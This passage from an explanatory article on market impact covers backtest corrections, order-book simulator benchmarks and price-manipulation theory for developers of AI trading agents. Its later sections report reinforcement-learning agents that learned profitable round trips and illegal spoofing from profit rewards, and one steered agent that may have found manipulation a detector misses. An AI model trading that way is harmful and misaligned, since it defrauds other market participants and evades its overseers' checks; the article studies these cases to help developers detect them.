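Under the square-root law, buying 1% of the day's volume in a share with a volatility of 2% raises the price by $0.5 \times 2\% \times 0.1 = 0.10\%$, and buying 4% raises it by 0.20%. A linear rule fitted to the 1% order would predict 0.40% for the 4% order. For an order of 0.1%, it would predict 0.01%, while the square-root law gives 0.03%. A linear correction fitted to medium-sized orders therefore overestimates the impact of large orders and underestimates the impact of small ones.

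The formula doesn't include the time taken to trade. Bouchaud and colleagues compare two metaorders of equal size, one making up 0.1% of the market's trading while it runs and the other 1%. Both have about the same impact, so an agent can't avoid the cost just by trading more slowly.

### Evidence from Tokyo, Apple and a crypto exchange

Most early studies used the private records of a single fund or broker, and their estimates of the exponent (the power of $Q$ to which impact is proportional) ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, had something much better, namely every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with codes that identify the trading accounts. They treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from the same trader on the same day as one metaorder. This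 gave them 2,299 sets of stock data with more than 100,000 metaorders each. (They counted a stock twice if it had enough orders both before and after an upgrade of the trading system in 2015.)

The average exponent across stocks was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To find out how much of this variation was noise, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that followed an exact square-root law and analyzed them in the same way. The simulated exponents also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so the small shortfall from one half and most of the variation came from the limited sample. They then estimated the exponent separately for 1,293 active traders. These estimates averaged 0.493 and varied more, but the simulation again produced nearly as much variation.

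Sato and Kanazawa also used these data to reject two rival models. One links the exponent to the distribution of metaorder sizes, and the other to the distribution of the number of small orders in a metaorder. Both models give an exponent of about one half for a typical stock, but they imply that stocks with different distributions should have different exponents. The data showed no such correlation.

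Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on 178 trading days of Apple shares. The Nasdaq feed doesn't identify traders, so Vasaikar grouped periods in which buying or selling clearly dominated and treated each group as a metaorder. The first 20 days gave 1,012 metaorders. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66, which rules out impact proportional to order size. This is much weaker evidence than the Tokyo survey, because it covers only one stock and a group can mix several traders' orders. The mixing also inflates the constant $Y$. Correcting for this bias lowered it from 0.69 to 0.34.

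The law doesn't hold on every market, so a developer can't assume that a formula from the Tokyo exchange will work on a new kind of market. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) studied Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where a built-in tool lets traders split a large order and show the plan to everyone. For about 465,000 of these announced orders, impact grew with an exponent of only 0.30. For 4.3 million hidden metaorders, no single exponent fitted, because impact was nearly flat for small orders, rose steeply for medium ones and leveled off for large ones.

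### What is left of a 0.20% edge

Suppose an agent's backtest shows an average profit of 0.20% on each share it buys. Let the daily volatility be 2% and $Y$ be 0.5. An order for a fraction $f$ of the day's volume then has a peak impact of $1\% \times \sqrt{f}$.

The agent pays the peak price only for its last share. During execution the price climbs along the same square-root curve, and the average height of that curve is

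$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{x}\,dx = \frac{2}{3}$$

of its final height. The average cost of impact is therefore two thirds of the peak, and the profit per share is $0.20\% - \tfrac23 \times 1\% \times \sqrt{f}$. The table applies this to a stock with $100 million of trading a day.

| Order as share of daily volume | Peak impact | Average cost | Profit per share | Backtested profit | Profit after impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
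| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.18% | $200 | $179 |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.13% | $2,000 | $1,333 |
| 4% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.07% | $8,000 | $2,667 |
| 9% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0 | $18,000 | $0 |
| 10% | 0.32% | 0.21% | −0.01% | $20,000 | −$1,082 |

In the backtest, profit grows in proportion to the order, so the best order is the largest one the agent can afford. With impact included, profit peaks when the order is 4% of daily volume and falls to zero at 9%. At 4%, the order has raised the price of the last share by 0.20%, which uses up the whole edge on that share. Averaged over the order, a third of the backtested edge remains. This fraction is the same for any edge, volatility or $Y$, because at the best size the peak impact equals the edge and the average cost is two thirds of the peak.

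The example leaves out fees and assumes the agent later sells without moving the price. If selling costs as much as buying, the best size falls to 1% of daily volume, and the profit falls to zero at 2.25%. The best size is also sensitive to $Y$. With the two values Vasaikar gives for Apple, it would be 8.7% or 2.1% of daily volume in the original example. So even if the square-root relationship is exactly right, a developer whose estimate of $Y$ is off by a factor of two gets the order size wrong by a factor of four.

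### After the order ends

Once the buying stops, the price tends to fall back part of the way. The part of the impact that disappears is called temporary, and the rest is called permanent. In *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019) followed prices after more than 8 million metaorders in US shares from 2007 to 2010. On average, impact had fallen to two thirds of its peak by the close of the same day, and to about one third after several weeks. The long-run figure is uncertain because ordinary price movements are much larger than the effect after 50 days, and one of the curves the researchers fitted to the data declines to zero.

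In a backtest that runs over many days, the price impact that remains after an order also matters. In the example, after a buy order for 4% of the volume, the closing price would still be about 0.13% above the recorded one. An agent that buys again the next morning therefore starts from a higher price than the one in the log.

Impact can also make a live account look better than it is. Just after that order, the price is 0.20% above its starting point, but the agent has paid an average of only 0.13% above that point. Valued at the current price, the account shows a 0.07% gain, even if the agent's forecast was worthless. By the close, the impact has typically fallen to two thirds of its peak, which erases the gain.

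### Mechanics or information

A serious weakness of trading records as evidence about causes is that traders don't buy at random. They buy when they expect the price to rise, and if they are right, it would have risen somewhat without them. The measured impact of a metaorder therefore mixes the market's reaction to the order with the trader's skill at prediction.

The survey *Market Impact* (2022) describes the traditional view that impact reflects information, as in Kyle's model. Sellers charge a large buyer more because the buyer may know something. *How efficiency shapes market impact* (2011) extends this view to explain why impact grows more slowly than order size. In its theory, competition pushes the average price that informed traders pay toward the price that remains after the decline, which fits the two-thirds figure. But this is one of the two models that Sato and Kanazawa rejected,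 because its exponent depends on how traders split their orders.

In the mechanical view, a purchase's effect on the price doesn't depend on what the buyer knows. Suppose few shares are for sale near today's price, and the number offered at each higher price is proportional to how far that price is above today's. A rise of $d$ then brings out a total number of shares proportional to $d^2$, so buying $Q$ shares raises the price in proportion to $\sqrt{Q}$.

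Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanical view on Tokyo data in *The "double" square-root law*. They kept every order and price unchanged but shuffled the traders' identities, then grouped orders under the new identities into synthetic metaorders. No trader had planned these metaorders, so there was no private information behind them as a whole. Yet their impact followed the same square-root curve as that of real metaorders. Maitrier and colleagues conclude that impact is essentially mechanical.

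This conclusion is a little too strong. The shuffling changed the labels but left the real orders in place, including any from informed traders. Since orders on the exchange are anonymous, other traders may treat every order as carrying an average amount of information. Impact would then look the same for informed and uninformed orders without being purely mechanical. Placing orders at random would be a better test. Maitrier and colleagues mention an unpublished 2010 trial of this kind, which also found similar impact.

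Other evidence suggests that a trader's information affects the price mostly after the order is complete. In *Is market impact a measure of the information value of trades?*, Gomes and Waelbroeck (2015) studied institutional trades, about a quarter of which were labeled as made only to manage the investor's cash flows. These trades had about the same impact as the others during execution. Afterward, their impact disappeared almost completely within two to five days, while the impact of the others fell by about a third. *A Million Metaorder Analysis of Market Impact on the Bitcoin* (2014) similarly finds almost no permanent impact for orders unrelated to the rest of the market's trading.

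The Hyperliquid data suggest the opposite, at least for a market where some orders are public. Barone and Lillo compared announced and hidden orders with similar durations and shares of trading, and found that the hidden ones had typically moved the price 2.3 times as much by the end of execution. This would make sense if other traders think that someone who announces a purchase probably isn't trading on private information. But traders chose whether to announce, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

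A third explanation, in *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026), derives the square-root law from the fact that price changes are nearly unpredictable. If a trader's regular buying made prices predictable, others would trade on the pattern until it disappeared. Impact therefore depends on the strategy and is closer to linear for strategies with strong short-term information. Bouchaud and colleagues object that the market would have to pick out one trader's orders from an anonymous stream. They add that the law seems to hold in their hedge fund's data even for isolated metaorders, which one reading of Bonart's theory rules out. Bonart replies in *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026) with a model in which many traders remove the predictable pattern although none can reconstruct the strategy. Bouchaud and colleagues favor a mechanical origin but concede that their own theory produces the square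 root only when a metaorder makes up a much larger share of trading than real ones usually do.

The dispute matters to a developer because the law is based on other traders' orders. If impact is mechanical, the law should also hold for a new agent. If impact reflects information, an agent with unusually good forecasts may face a different law. Bonart warns that after a real change in trading style or capital, the old law "may become useless". The developer also can't quickly check the law on the agent's own orders. An impact of 0.10% is tiny compared with a daily volatility of 2%, so if each order takes a day, distinguishing the impact from zero would take about 1,600 orders.

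The law seems most reliable for predicting the cost of executing an order on an anonymous exchange, where cash-flow trades and other trades had similar impact. It is less reliable for predicting where the price settles afterward, which seems to depend on what the agent knows.

### Training a trader with impact

If developers also train an agent in the sandbox, the costs there influence what it learns. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, trained agents to trade the shares in the NASDAQ 100 index, using five standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and daily data from 2010 onward. They kept 2025 for the final evaluation. In one condition, agents paid a flat 0.10% on every trade. In the other, they paid half the spread, 0.05% by default, plus an impact cost that rose with the order's share of daily volume. (The impact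 cost per share was linear in these runs, although the software also offers the square-root law.)

An agent using the TD3 algorithm with default settings changed its behavior the most. Under the flat fee, it traded 19% of its portfolio every day and paid about $200,000 a day in costs. When its environment included price impact, it traded 1% and paid $8,000 a day, while its total return fell only from 22% to 18%.

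The ranking of the algorithms changed too. After Abbade and Costa tuned the training settings, the PPO algorithm returned 34% and TD3 returned 24% under the flat fee, but with price impact PPO returned 25% and TD3 returned 30%. In a version of the task that allowed borrowing and bets on falling prices, one algorithm went from heavy losses under the flat fee to a small gain with price impact, while another did worse.

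Abbade and Costa scored each agent on past prices under the costs it had trained with. They did not charge the flat-fee agents for impact, so these returns don't measure how far the flat-fee backtest was wrong. Small orders can also cost less in the impact condition, where the rate starts at 0.05% instead of 0.10%, and this may explain some of the improvements. The drop in trading is better evidence. An agent that pays the same rate for every order size has no reason to keep its orders small, so a flat fee can teach it to place large orders, for which the backtest is least reliable.

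### Correcting a backtest

For ordinary shares, impact is regular enough that a developer can correct a sandbox test for it. The developer estimates $Y$ for the market and subtracts $\tfrac23 Y\sigma\sqrt{Q/V}$ from the profit on each share. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) instead generates impact inside a simulator, and also finds that leaving out the strategy's own impact overstates its profit.

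The correction is well supported for metaorders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. Bucci and colleagues found that impact is closer to linear below that range. Maitrier and colleagues found that impact levels off for the very largest orders, but this may be because traders place such orders only when many shares are on offer. An agent that places them at any time shouldn't count on its impact levelling off in the same way.

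$Q$ also has to include the orders of every copy of the agent. Bucci and colleagues cite evidence that metaorders from different investors on the same day move the price like a single order of their combined net size. Suppose nine customers each run a copy of the agent in the example, and each copy buys 1% of the day's volume in the same stock. If we correct for the price impact of only one copy, we predict a profit of 0.13% per share. But the copies together buy 9% of the volume, which moves the price enough that on average they make nothing.

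## Simulated markets that react, and agents that exploit their errors

Subtracting an average cost corrects the profit from a backtest, but not the recorded prices the agent observes. To train or test an agent that reads the order book before each order, a developer needs a simulated market that changes after every order. But the agent may learn to profit from the simulator's mistakes.

### Recorded, programmed and generated traders

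Market replay is the more careful kind of backtest. The agent trades against the recorded order book, but the recorded traders never react. An agent-based simulator replaces those traders with programs that follow trading rules and can respond to the current price. A generative order-book model is a neural network trained on past records to predict the next message to the exchange, such as a new order or a cancellation, much as a language model predicts the next word. The developer inserts the agent's orders into the stream of messages, and the network generates the messages that follow.

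*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) uses the open-source simulator ABIDES to compare replaying recorded orders with simulating programmed traders. In the replay, an agent placed one market order, twice the size of the best waiting offer, into an hour of recorded orders. It did this 200 times at different moments, buying in half the runs and selling in the other half. The price jumped and then moved back toward the path it would have taken without the order, and after sales it returned to that path completely.

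The programmed market had 100 traders who bought or sold at random, at prices based on noisy estimates of the share's value. The agent took everything on offer within 1% of the best price. Each run was repeated with the same random numbers but without the agent's order, so the difference between the two price paths was the effect of the order. This time the price settled at a new level. The order changed how many shares the programmed traders held, and therefore how much they would pay for more. Some of them also accepted the new market price instead of waiting for a better one.

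Neither result matches real metaorders, whose impact fades over days and weeks. Balch and colleagues do not claim that either method is better. They point out that nobody can rerun a real trading day without the order, so the same comparison cannot be made in the real market.

The developer of programmed traders must also choose, for example, how many traders of each type to include and how strongly they respond to the price. These choices determine the market's reaction, and *LOB-Bench* describes such simulators as notoriously hard to calibrate. Generative models learn from real orders instead of following written rules, but the developer then has to find out what reaction the model has learned.

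### Why resemblance to past data is not enough

Developers usually judge a generative model by how closely its output resembles real data. *LOB-Bench* compares generated and real order books on the distributions of the spread, the volumes on offer, the time between messages and other quantities. It also trains a second network to tell the two apart. In its tests on Alphabet and Intel shares, networks that generate one message at a time did better than a classic statistical model, but their errors grew the longer they ran.

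It also compares the average price change after each type of order. A replay would pass this test perfectly, so passing it doesn't show that a simulation gets market impact right. Recorded purchases tend to precede price rises, and a replay reproduces both. But the record contains only what followed the orders that traders chose to send, not what one more order would have caused.

A simulator can therefore resemble real market data without reacting to an agent's trades. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, measured both resemblance and market impact for 13 simulators. On AMD shares, a plain replay was closer to real data than any of five neural models on all three distance measures, yet trades in it had no measurable impact. The ranking by resemblance was also a poor guide to which simulators had realistic impact. Its correlation with the ranking by impact was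 0.54 on Alphabet shares and −0.71 on Microsoft shares.

### Injecting orders into a generated market

Nigmatulin and colleagues tested how simulated markets react by adding orders that were not in the recorded data. Their five neural models had learned from orders for eight large Nasdaq stocks between 2022 and 2025. They tested each one on January 2026 data for five stocks, four of them among the original eight, for a total of 25 model-stock pairs.

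The test begins with free generation, in which the model runs without injected orders. In real markets, purchases tend to follow purchases, partly because investors split their metaorders into smaller orders, yet price changes are nearly unpredictable. This is possible only if other traders keep absorbing the pressure. The test therefore measures how long the direction of trades stays predictable and how the typical price move grows with time. If the move grows as $t^H$, an $H$ of 0.5 corresponds to a random walk, and a higher $H$ means that price trends tend to continue. The real AMD data had an $H$ of 0.54. Two of the models had more persistent trades than the real market and an $H$ of 0.58, so their simulated traders absorbed too little of the pressure.

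All five models failed this phase on every stock, partly because their prices drifted even when nobody intervened, in one case by 251 ticks on AMD (a tick is the smallest possible price step). The replay passed because its orders are the real ones. Free generation can therefore expose a bad simulator, but passing it does not show that a simulator reacts.

The next phase injects a metaorder. After a stretch of real data, the tester inserts a market order of typical size, lets the model generate a few hundred messages, inserts another order, and continues until there have been 100. The spacing makes the metaorder 10% of all market orders during its execution. The tester does this once with purchases and once with sales, and calculates

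$$I = \tfrac12\left(I_{\text{buy}} - I_{\text{sell}}\right)$$

This removes any drift that is the same in both runs. For example, if the orders move the price by 10 and the price also drifts up by 3 on its own, it ends at +13 after the purchases and −7 after the sales, and the formula gives 10. The tester then fits the curve $I = a\,q^{\delta}$, where $q$ is the amount traded so far as a share of the day's volume. The exponent $\delta$ should be about 0.5 if the simulated market follows the square-root law.

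Each order would have some impact even if nobody reacted, because it takes shares out of the book. To separate this mechanical part from the network's reaction, the tester does every run twice, with the same starting data and random numbers. The injected orders trade in the simulated book both times, but the network's inputs include them in the "visible" run and omit them in the "blind" run. The difference between the two runs is the reaction that the network has learned.

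The exponent alone could not have shown this. Nigmatulin and colleagues also tested replays that used simple hand-written rules to move the price. These replays contained no learned traders, but their exponents on AMD were 0.73 to 0.81, within the range of the neural models.

Finally, the tester injects a shorter metaorder of ten orders and then waits ten times as long as the execution took. In a real market, impact would fall to about two thirds of its peak within one or two execution times and about half by the end of the test. The table gives the results for AMD.

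| Market | Distance from real data | Exponent $\delta$ | Constant $Y$ | Visible impact ÷ blind impact | Final impact ÷ peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real metaorders | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | about 0.5 |
| Plain replay | 0.060 | no impact | no impact | – | – |
| S5-120M | 0.142 | 0.66 | 2.2 | 21 | 1.19 |
| S5-4k | 0.171 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 26 | 1.15 |
| Mamba3 | 0.106 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 1.16 |
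| Mamba3-4k | 0.128 | 0.93 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 1.36 |
| GDN | 0.139 | 0.90 | 8.6 | 12 | 0.88 |

All 25 pairs had a measurable impact law, and in every pair the visible impact was at least three times the blind impact. This is good evidence that the networks had learned to react to orders, although they were trained only to predict the next piece of a message. Of the five networks, Mamba3 most closely resembled the real data, but S5-120M had a more realistic exponent and constant.

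The learned reaction did not match the square-root law. Across all pairs, the exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and none of the 95% intervals included the law's 0.5. The impact was also far too large. On AMD, the metaorder of only about 2,000 shares moved the simulated price by 0.17 to 0.70%, while the law implies roughly 0.04%. The error was worst for Electronic Arts, the one stock outside the training data, where impact was up to about 100 times too large.

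Nigmatulin and colleagues found no credible decay after the orders stopped. In most pairs, the price kept moving in the direction of the metaorder. In a few, it fell back, by as much as 82% on Alphabet shares, but in those cases the price also drifted strongly without any orders, and the researchers attribute the fall to drift. This explanation is not entirely satisfying, because combining purchases with sales should already have removed any drift common to both.

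They suspect that excessive impact and missing decay have the same cause. In a real market, each small push fades before the next one arrives, so 100 pushes add up to much less than 100 times one push. To bring the price back, a network would need to retain some information about the price before the metaorder began. But the models took in at most 4,000 messages at once, and the metaorders lasted from 12,000 to 73,000 messages. Versions with longer windows did no better, though even those windows were too short to test the idea properly.

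Three simpler reactive simulators had the opposite fault, with no measurable impact law on AMD. They are statistical models that generate orders at random, at rates that depend on the state of the market or on recent orders. An agent trained in one of them could learn that large orders are nearly free, while an agent trained in one of the neural models would probably trade too little.

The benchmark is limited to one month, one exchange and one trading rate per stock. Its results also show that a tester with only a few days of data can easily be overconfident. With data from fewer than five trading days, the calculated interval for the exponent was often narrower than with all 20 days, but it contained the 20-day estimate only 40 to 68% of the time. Adding more simulated runs from the same few days doesn't fix this.

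### Profits from a round trip

If a simulated market reacts incorrectly to trades, an agent can exploit the error. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define a round trip as a sequence of trades that leaves the trader with as many shares as at the start. They call it a price manipulation if its expected profit is positive. The trader has no information about the share's value and profits only from how the trades move the price.

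Suppose the price moves at a rate equal to the square root of the trading speed, up for purchases and down for sales, and never recovers by itself. An agent buys 1 unit an hour for four hours. The price rises by 1 each hour, to 4 above its starting point, so the agent pays an average of 2 above the starting price. The 4 units therefore cost 8 more than they would have at the starting price. The agent then sells all 4 units within one hour. The square root of 4 is 2, so the price falls only from 4 to 2 above its starting point. The agent receives an average of 3 above the starting price, or 12 more in total than the units would have sold for at that price, and makes a profit of 4.

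If the price moved in proportion to speed, it would fall by 4 during the fast sale, the agent would receive 8, and the profit would be 0. The table also gives the result for the reverse order of trades and for a rule in which impact grows with the square of the speed.

| Price moves with | Buy slowly, sell fast | Buy fast, sell slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square root of speed | +4 | −4 |
| Speed | 0 | 0 |
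| Square of speed | −24 | +24 |

Any curve in the rule makes one of the two sequences profitable. Under the square-root rule, the profitable sequence leaves the price 2 higher but changes nothing else, so an agent could repeat it and earn another 4 every five hours, without limit. Huberman and Stanzl prove that if impact is permanent and follows the same rule at all times, only a linear rule prevents unlimited profits of this kind.

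This doesn't mean that the square-root law makes real markets exploitable. The law concerns the size of a metaorder, while the rule in the example concerns its speed, and real impact decays. Gatheral (2008), in *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*, works out how the two have to fit together. Let the immediate impact of trading at speed $v$ be proportional to $v^{\delta}$ (here $\delta$ is an exponent for speed, not for size as in the benchmark), and let the part that remains after time $t$ be proportional to $t^{-\gamma}$. Buying very slowly and selling fast is then profitable unless

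$$\gamma + \delta \ge 1$$

For a square-root rule, $\delta$ is 0.5, so impact has to decay at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. If impact is permanent, $\gamma = 0$ and the rule again has to be linear. Gatheral cites estimates from real markets of about 0.6 for $\delta$ and 0.4 for $\gamma$, which are right at the boundary.

The condition is easy to violate by accident. Many models let impact decay exponentially because this is mathematically convenient, but Gatheral shows that exponential decay permits manipulation whenever impact depends nonlinearly on trading speed. Some combinations that satisfy the condition also allow manipulation, as Schneider and Lillo (2017) note in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*.

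These results suggest that the neural order-book models may allow profitable round trips. Their price impact hardly decayed, so round trips would all be unprofitable only if impact were linear in trading speed. Nigmatulin and colleagues did not test for linearity, because they injected orders at only one speed per stock. Repeating the injections at two or three speeds per stock would test it.

A developer can instead choose a model that excludes manipulation. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (Donier, Bonart and colleagues, 2015) models the orders that traders intend to place but have not yet revealed. A metaorder uses up these hidden orders near the current price, and new ones gradually replace them. In this model, price impact grows with the square root of the metaorder's size, and Donier and colleagues prove that no round trip makes money on average.

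Itkin (2026), in *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact*, reaches a similar result with a different mechanism, though only for costs measured in log prices. In Itkin's simulations, versions of the model with similar impact for a single order reacted differently to an order that came after heavy trading. A trading agent sends one order after another, so a simulator that passes the usual tests with isolated metaorders may still react wrongly to the agent's orders.

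### Agents that learned to manipulate

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested whether an agent would find a profitable round trip without knowing the impact rule. Their simulated market had nonlinear permanent impact and an additional temporary cost for fast trading. The agent traded over 21 steps and had to end with no shares. It observed only the time, its holdings and the current price. After training on 500 simulated rounds with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one.

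For comparison, a conventional trader knew the correct form of the impact rule but had to estimate its parameters from either 500 or 5,000 simulated metaorders before calculating the best strategy. The table gives average profits over 1,000 test rounds, in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money. The conventional trader's averages also cover 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

| Trader | Low volatility (0.002) | Medium volatility (0.003) | High volatility (0.0168) |
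| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the rule and its parameters | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Estimates parameters from 500 metaorders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Estimates parameters from 5,000 metaorders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Learning agent, 500 rounds | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At low volatility, when prices contain little noise, the conventional trader with 5,000 metaorders beat the learning agent. At medium volatility, the learning agent did better with a tenth of the data. Its profits were small but statistically significant at both levels. The conventional trader failed badly with 500 metaorders because errors in the estimated parameters led to large, unprofitable trades.

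At high volatility, no trader made a statistically significant profit. This result is the most relevant to real markets, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based that volatility level on Microsoft shares. The strategy may still be profitable under these conditions. The learning agent's average profit was 11, and given the spread of outcomes they report, it would take about 6,000 test rounds to distinguish that from zero.

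The experiment is weaker evidence that the agent discovered its strategy independently than the paper suggests. At each step, the reward was the price times the quantity bought, minus a trading cost, so the agent earned reward simply by buying. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, it sold first instead. The reward therefore determined the direction of the early trades, and the requirement to end with no shares forced the final sale. The market was also unusually easy to exploit. Trading 15 times as fast moved the price only 1.3 times as much, compared with 15 times under a linear rule and about 3.9 times under a square-root rule.

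Another form of manipulation works by changing other traders' beliefs. Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade, often to create a false appearance of demand. It is illegal in the United States. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a learning agent into a simulated market with 1,000 slower traders and 10 fast ones, who predicted short-term price moves from the balance of orders in the book. The agent could buy, sell, place bids slightly below the market price, cancel them or wait. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange, and its instructions did not mention spoofing.

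Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, placed large bids that were not meant to be filled, waited for the fast traders to bid up the price, then sold its shares and canceled the bids. Byrd trained a detector on the behavior of this program and other traders. The detector scores each sequence of twenty actions from 0 to 1.

| Trader | Average detector score | Profit per day |
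| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning agent that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule with the same actions as the unrestricted agent | 0.842 | $48,627 |
| Unrestricted learning agent | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Learning agent that the detector steers away from spoofing | 0.043 | $21,871 |

The unrestricted agent learned to spoof because spoofing paid far more than honest trading. Its profits came mainly from the fast traders. This is a more convincing case of discovery than the round-trip experiment, because the reward favored placing and canceling bids only through the profit they brought.

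In the last row of the table, the detector lowered the probability of actions that would look like spoofing. Byrd concludes that this steered agent remained profitable without learning to spoof, but the fast traders' losses make this doubtful. They lost an average of $83,964 a day when the steered agent was in the market, compared with $1,776 when the agent could not place or cancel bids. The steered agent may have found an honest way to use its extra actions, or it may have found a kind of manipulation that the detector doesn't recognize, which Byrd acknowledges such guidance cannot prevent.

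### An artifact or a warning?

Suppose a developer's agent makes money from round trips in a sandbox. If the strategy exploits an error in the simulator, it will probably lose money on a real exchange. If it exploits a real weakness in the market, the developer may be about to release an agent that manipulates prices.

Finance theorists often assume that a model is wrong if price manipulation is profitable in it. Gatheral, Schied and Slynko, in *Exponential Resilience and Decay of Market Impact*, call price manipulation an undesirable feature that should lead to the rejection of a model. The assumption is reasonable for simple round trips, since other traders would already have taken any easy profit. But rejecting every simulator in which manipulation pays would be a mistake, because real traders do manipulate markets. Byrd cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange, as well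 as 16 spoofing cases that the US derivatives regulator filed and resolved in 2020, one of which settled for $920 million.

One way to judge a simulated profit is to check who loses the money. The market of Tsaknaki and colleagues has no other traders, only a formula for the price. The agent can keep profiting from that formula however often it uses it, so the profit is little evidence of what would happen in real markets. In Byrd's market, the losers are traders who react to the order book. Spoofers have exploited such reactions in real markets, so the strategy is a credible warning. The size of the profit is much less credible, because the simulated fast traders lose money day after day without changing their rules.

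The developer can also compare the price reaction that the agent exploits with real data. In the four-hour example, buying 4 units slowly raises the price by 4, while buying them fast raises it by only 2. The speed of a real metaorder has little effect on its price impact, so the profit in the example is an artifact of the simulation.

Even a real irregularity may be too small to exploit. Schneider and Lillo studied Italian government bonds, where trading one bond also moves the price of others. In theory, in a market without manipulation, a trade in bond A should move bond B as much as an equal trade in B moves A. They found statistically significant violations of this rule in some pairs of bonds. Yet the simple strategies they examined would not have made money, because the bid-ask spread cost more than the violation was worth. In the four-hour example, the agent trades 8 units in total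 to earn 4, so a trading cost of 0.5 per unit would also remove the whole profit.

Another option is to run the finished strategy, without retraining it, in a different type of simulator. If the profit disappears in a model that has the same impact curve but excludes profitable round trips, it probably came from a flaw in the first simulator. This test doesn't work for spoofing, because the proof by Donier and colleagues covers orders that trade, and their model does not represent bids that a trader cancels to mislead others. A spoofing strategy would therefore fail in that model whether or not it works on a real exchange.

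A developer can narrow down the source of an agent's profits by repeating the test with the agent's orders hidden from the simulated traders. Profits from spoofing should vanish, since they depend on other traders seeing the false bids. Any profits that remain come from something else, such as the mechanics of the simulated order book or a good forecast. The comparison identifies which reaction the developer needs to check against real data.

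The developer can't legally test a suspected spoofing strategy on a real exchange. Researchers could instead use records that identify trading accounts, like those Sato and Kanazawa used for Tokyo, to find large bids that one account placed and soon canceled. They could then measure how other accounts traded while those bids were open.

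## How other participants change their beliefs and rules

The fast traders in Byrd's simulated market lost money to the spoofing agent day after day but never changed how they traded. Real traders who keep losing money usually drop the signal that misleads them, copy a more successful competitor or look for whoever is profiting at their expense. A simulator that perfectly reproduces real traders' current reactions may therefore still give a bad forecast, because releasing the agent gives them a reason to react differently.

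### A dealer who learns

A dealer raises the price of a share by 1 cent for every 100 shares that someone buys, then lets it fall back within an hour. An agent buys 400 shares every Monday at ten o'clock. As long as the dealer keeps to this rule, the agent's effect on the price is ordinary market impact, which a developer who has measured the rule can predict.

After a few months the dealer notices the pattern and starts raising the price by 5 cents just before ten. This is an example of reflexivity, because the agent's purchases changed the dealer's beliefs, the new beliefs changed the dealer's rule, and the agent now trades in a market it helped create. A simulator fitted to the first few months now understates the cost by 5 cents a share.

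What other participants learn can also help the agent. If sellers conclude that the Monday buyer has no private information, they may compete to offer shares at ten.

Whether the dealer's rule has changed depends partly on how much we include in the rule. A dealer who always raises the price after seeing the same purchase five weeks in a row follows a fixed rule for learning, which a simulator could include. So reflexivity doesn't make prediction impossible in principle, but the developer has to know how other participants learn as well as how they react today.

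### Soros on thinking participants

The best-known account of reflexivity in markets comes from the investor George Soros, who restated it in a 2013 article in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*. He starts from fallibility, the principle that people's views of a situation they take part in never match it perfectly. He then gives thinking a cognitive function, in which people try to understand the world, and a manipulative function, in which they try to change it to their advantage. When both operate at once, people can't simply check their views against the facts, because the facts partly depend on those views. Soros contrasts "It is raining", which is true or false whatever anyone believes, with "I love you", which may affect the listener and, through the listener's response, the speaker's own feelings.

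In markets, a price can change the thing it is supposed to measure. For example, a company with overpriced shares can increase its earnings per share by issuing more shares, which makes the high price look justified for a while. Soros calls feedback negative when it brings people's views and reality closer together and positive when it drives them further apart.

Soros is pessimistic about testing social theories because an experimenter can repeat a test only by restoring the original conditions. In a market, those include what the participants were thinking, which nobody can observe directly. He therefore expects such tests to support generalizations about a particular time and context instead of universal laws. A backtest can reasonably be read the same way, as evidence about the market and period it covers.

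The main objection in the same journal issue is Guala's *Reflexivity and equilibria* (2013), which argues that standard economic theory can already describe these feedback loops. It can use models with several equilibria (outcomes that sustain themselves once people expect them) or with cascades in which people copy one another. The difficulty is that participants and theorists sometimes lack the information to identify the equilibria and the tipping points between them. Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on Soros*, add that reflexivity doesn't clearly separate the social sciences from physics.

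Guala's objection seems right, but it helps a tester only a little. A developer who knows that a market has two equilibria, but not where the tipping point is, can't forecast which equilibrium will follow the agent's release.

Soros leaves open whether a computerized trading program counts as a thinking participant. A tester doesn't need to settle this, because a program's rule changes when its owner retrains it on last month's prices, just as a trader's rule changes when the trader has a change of mind.

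### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Economists had debated a simpler version of the problem since the 1920s. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public forecasts of the economy are impossible in principle, because people act on them. If a forecaster changes the forecast to allow for people's reaction, they react differently to the new forecast, and so on without end.

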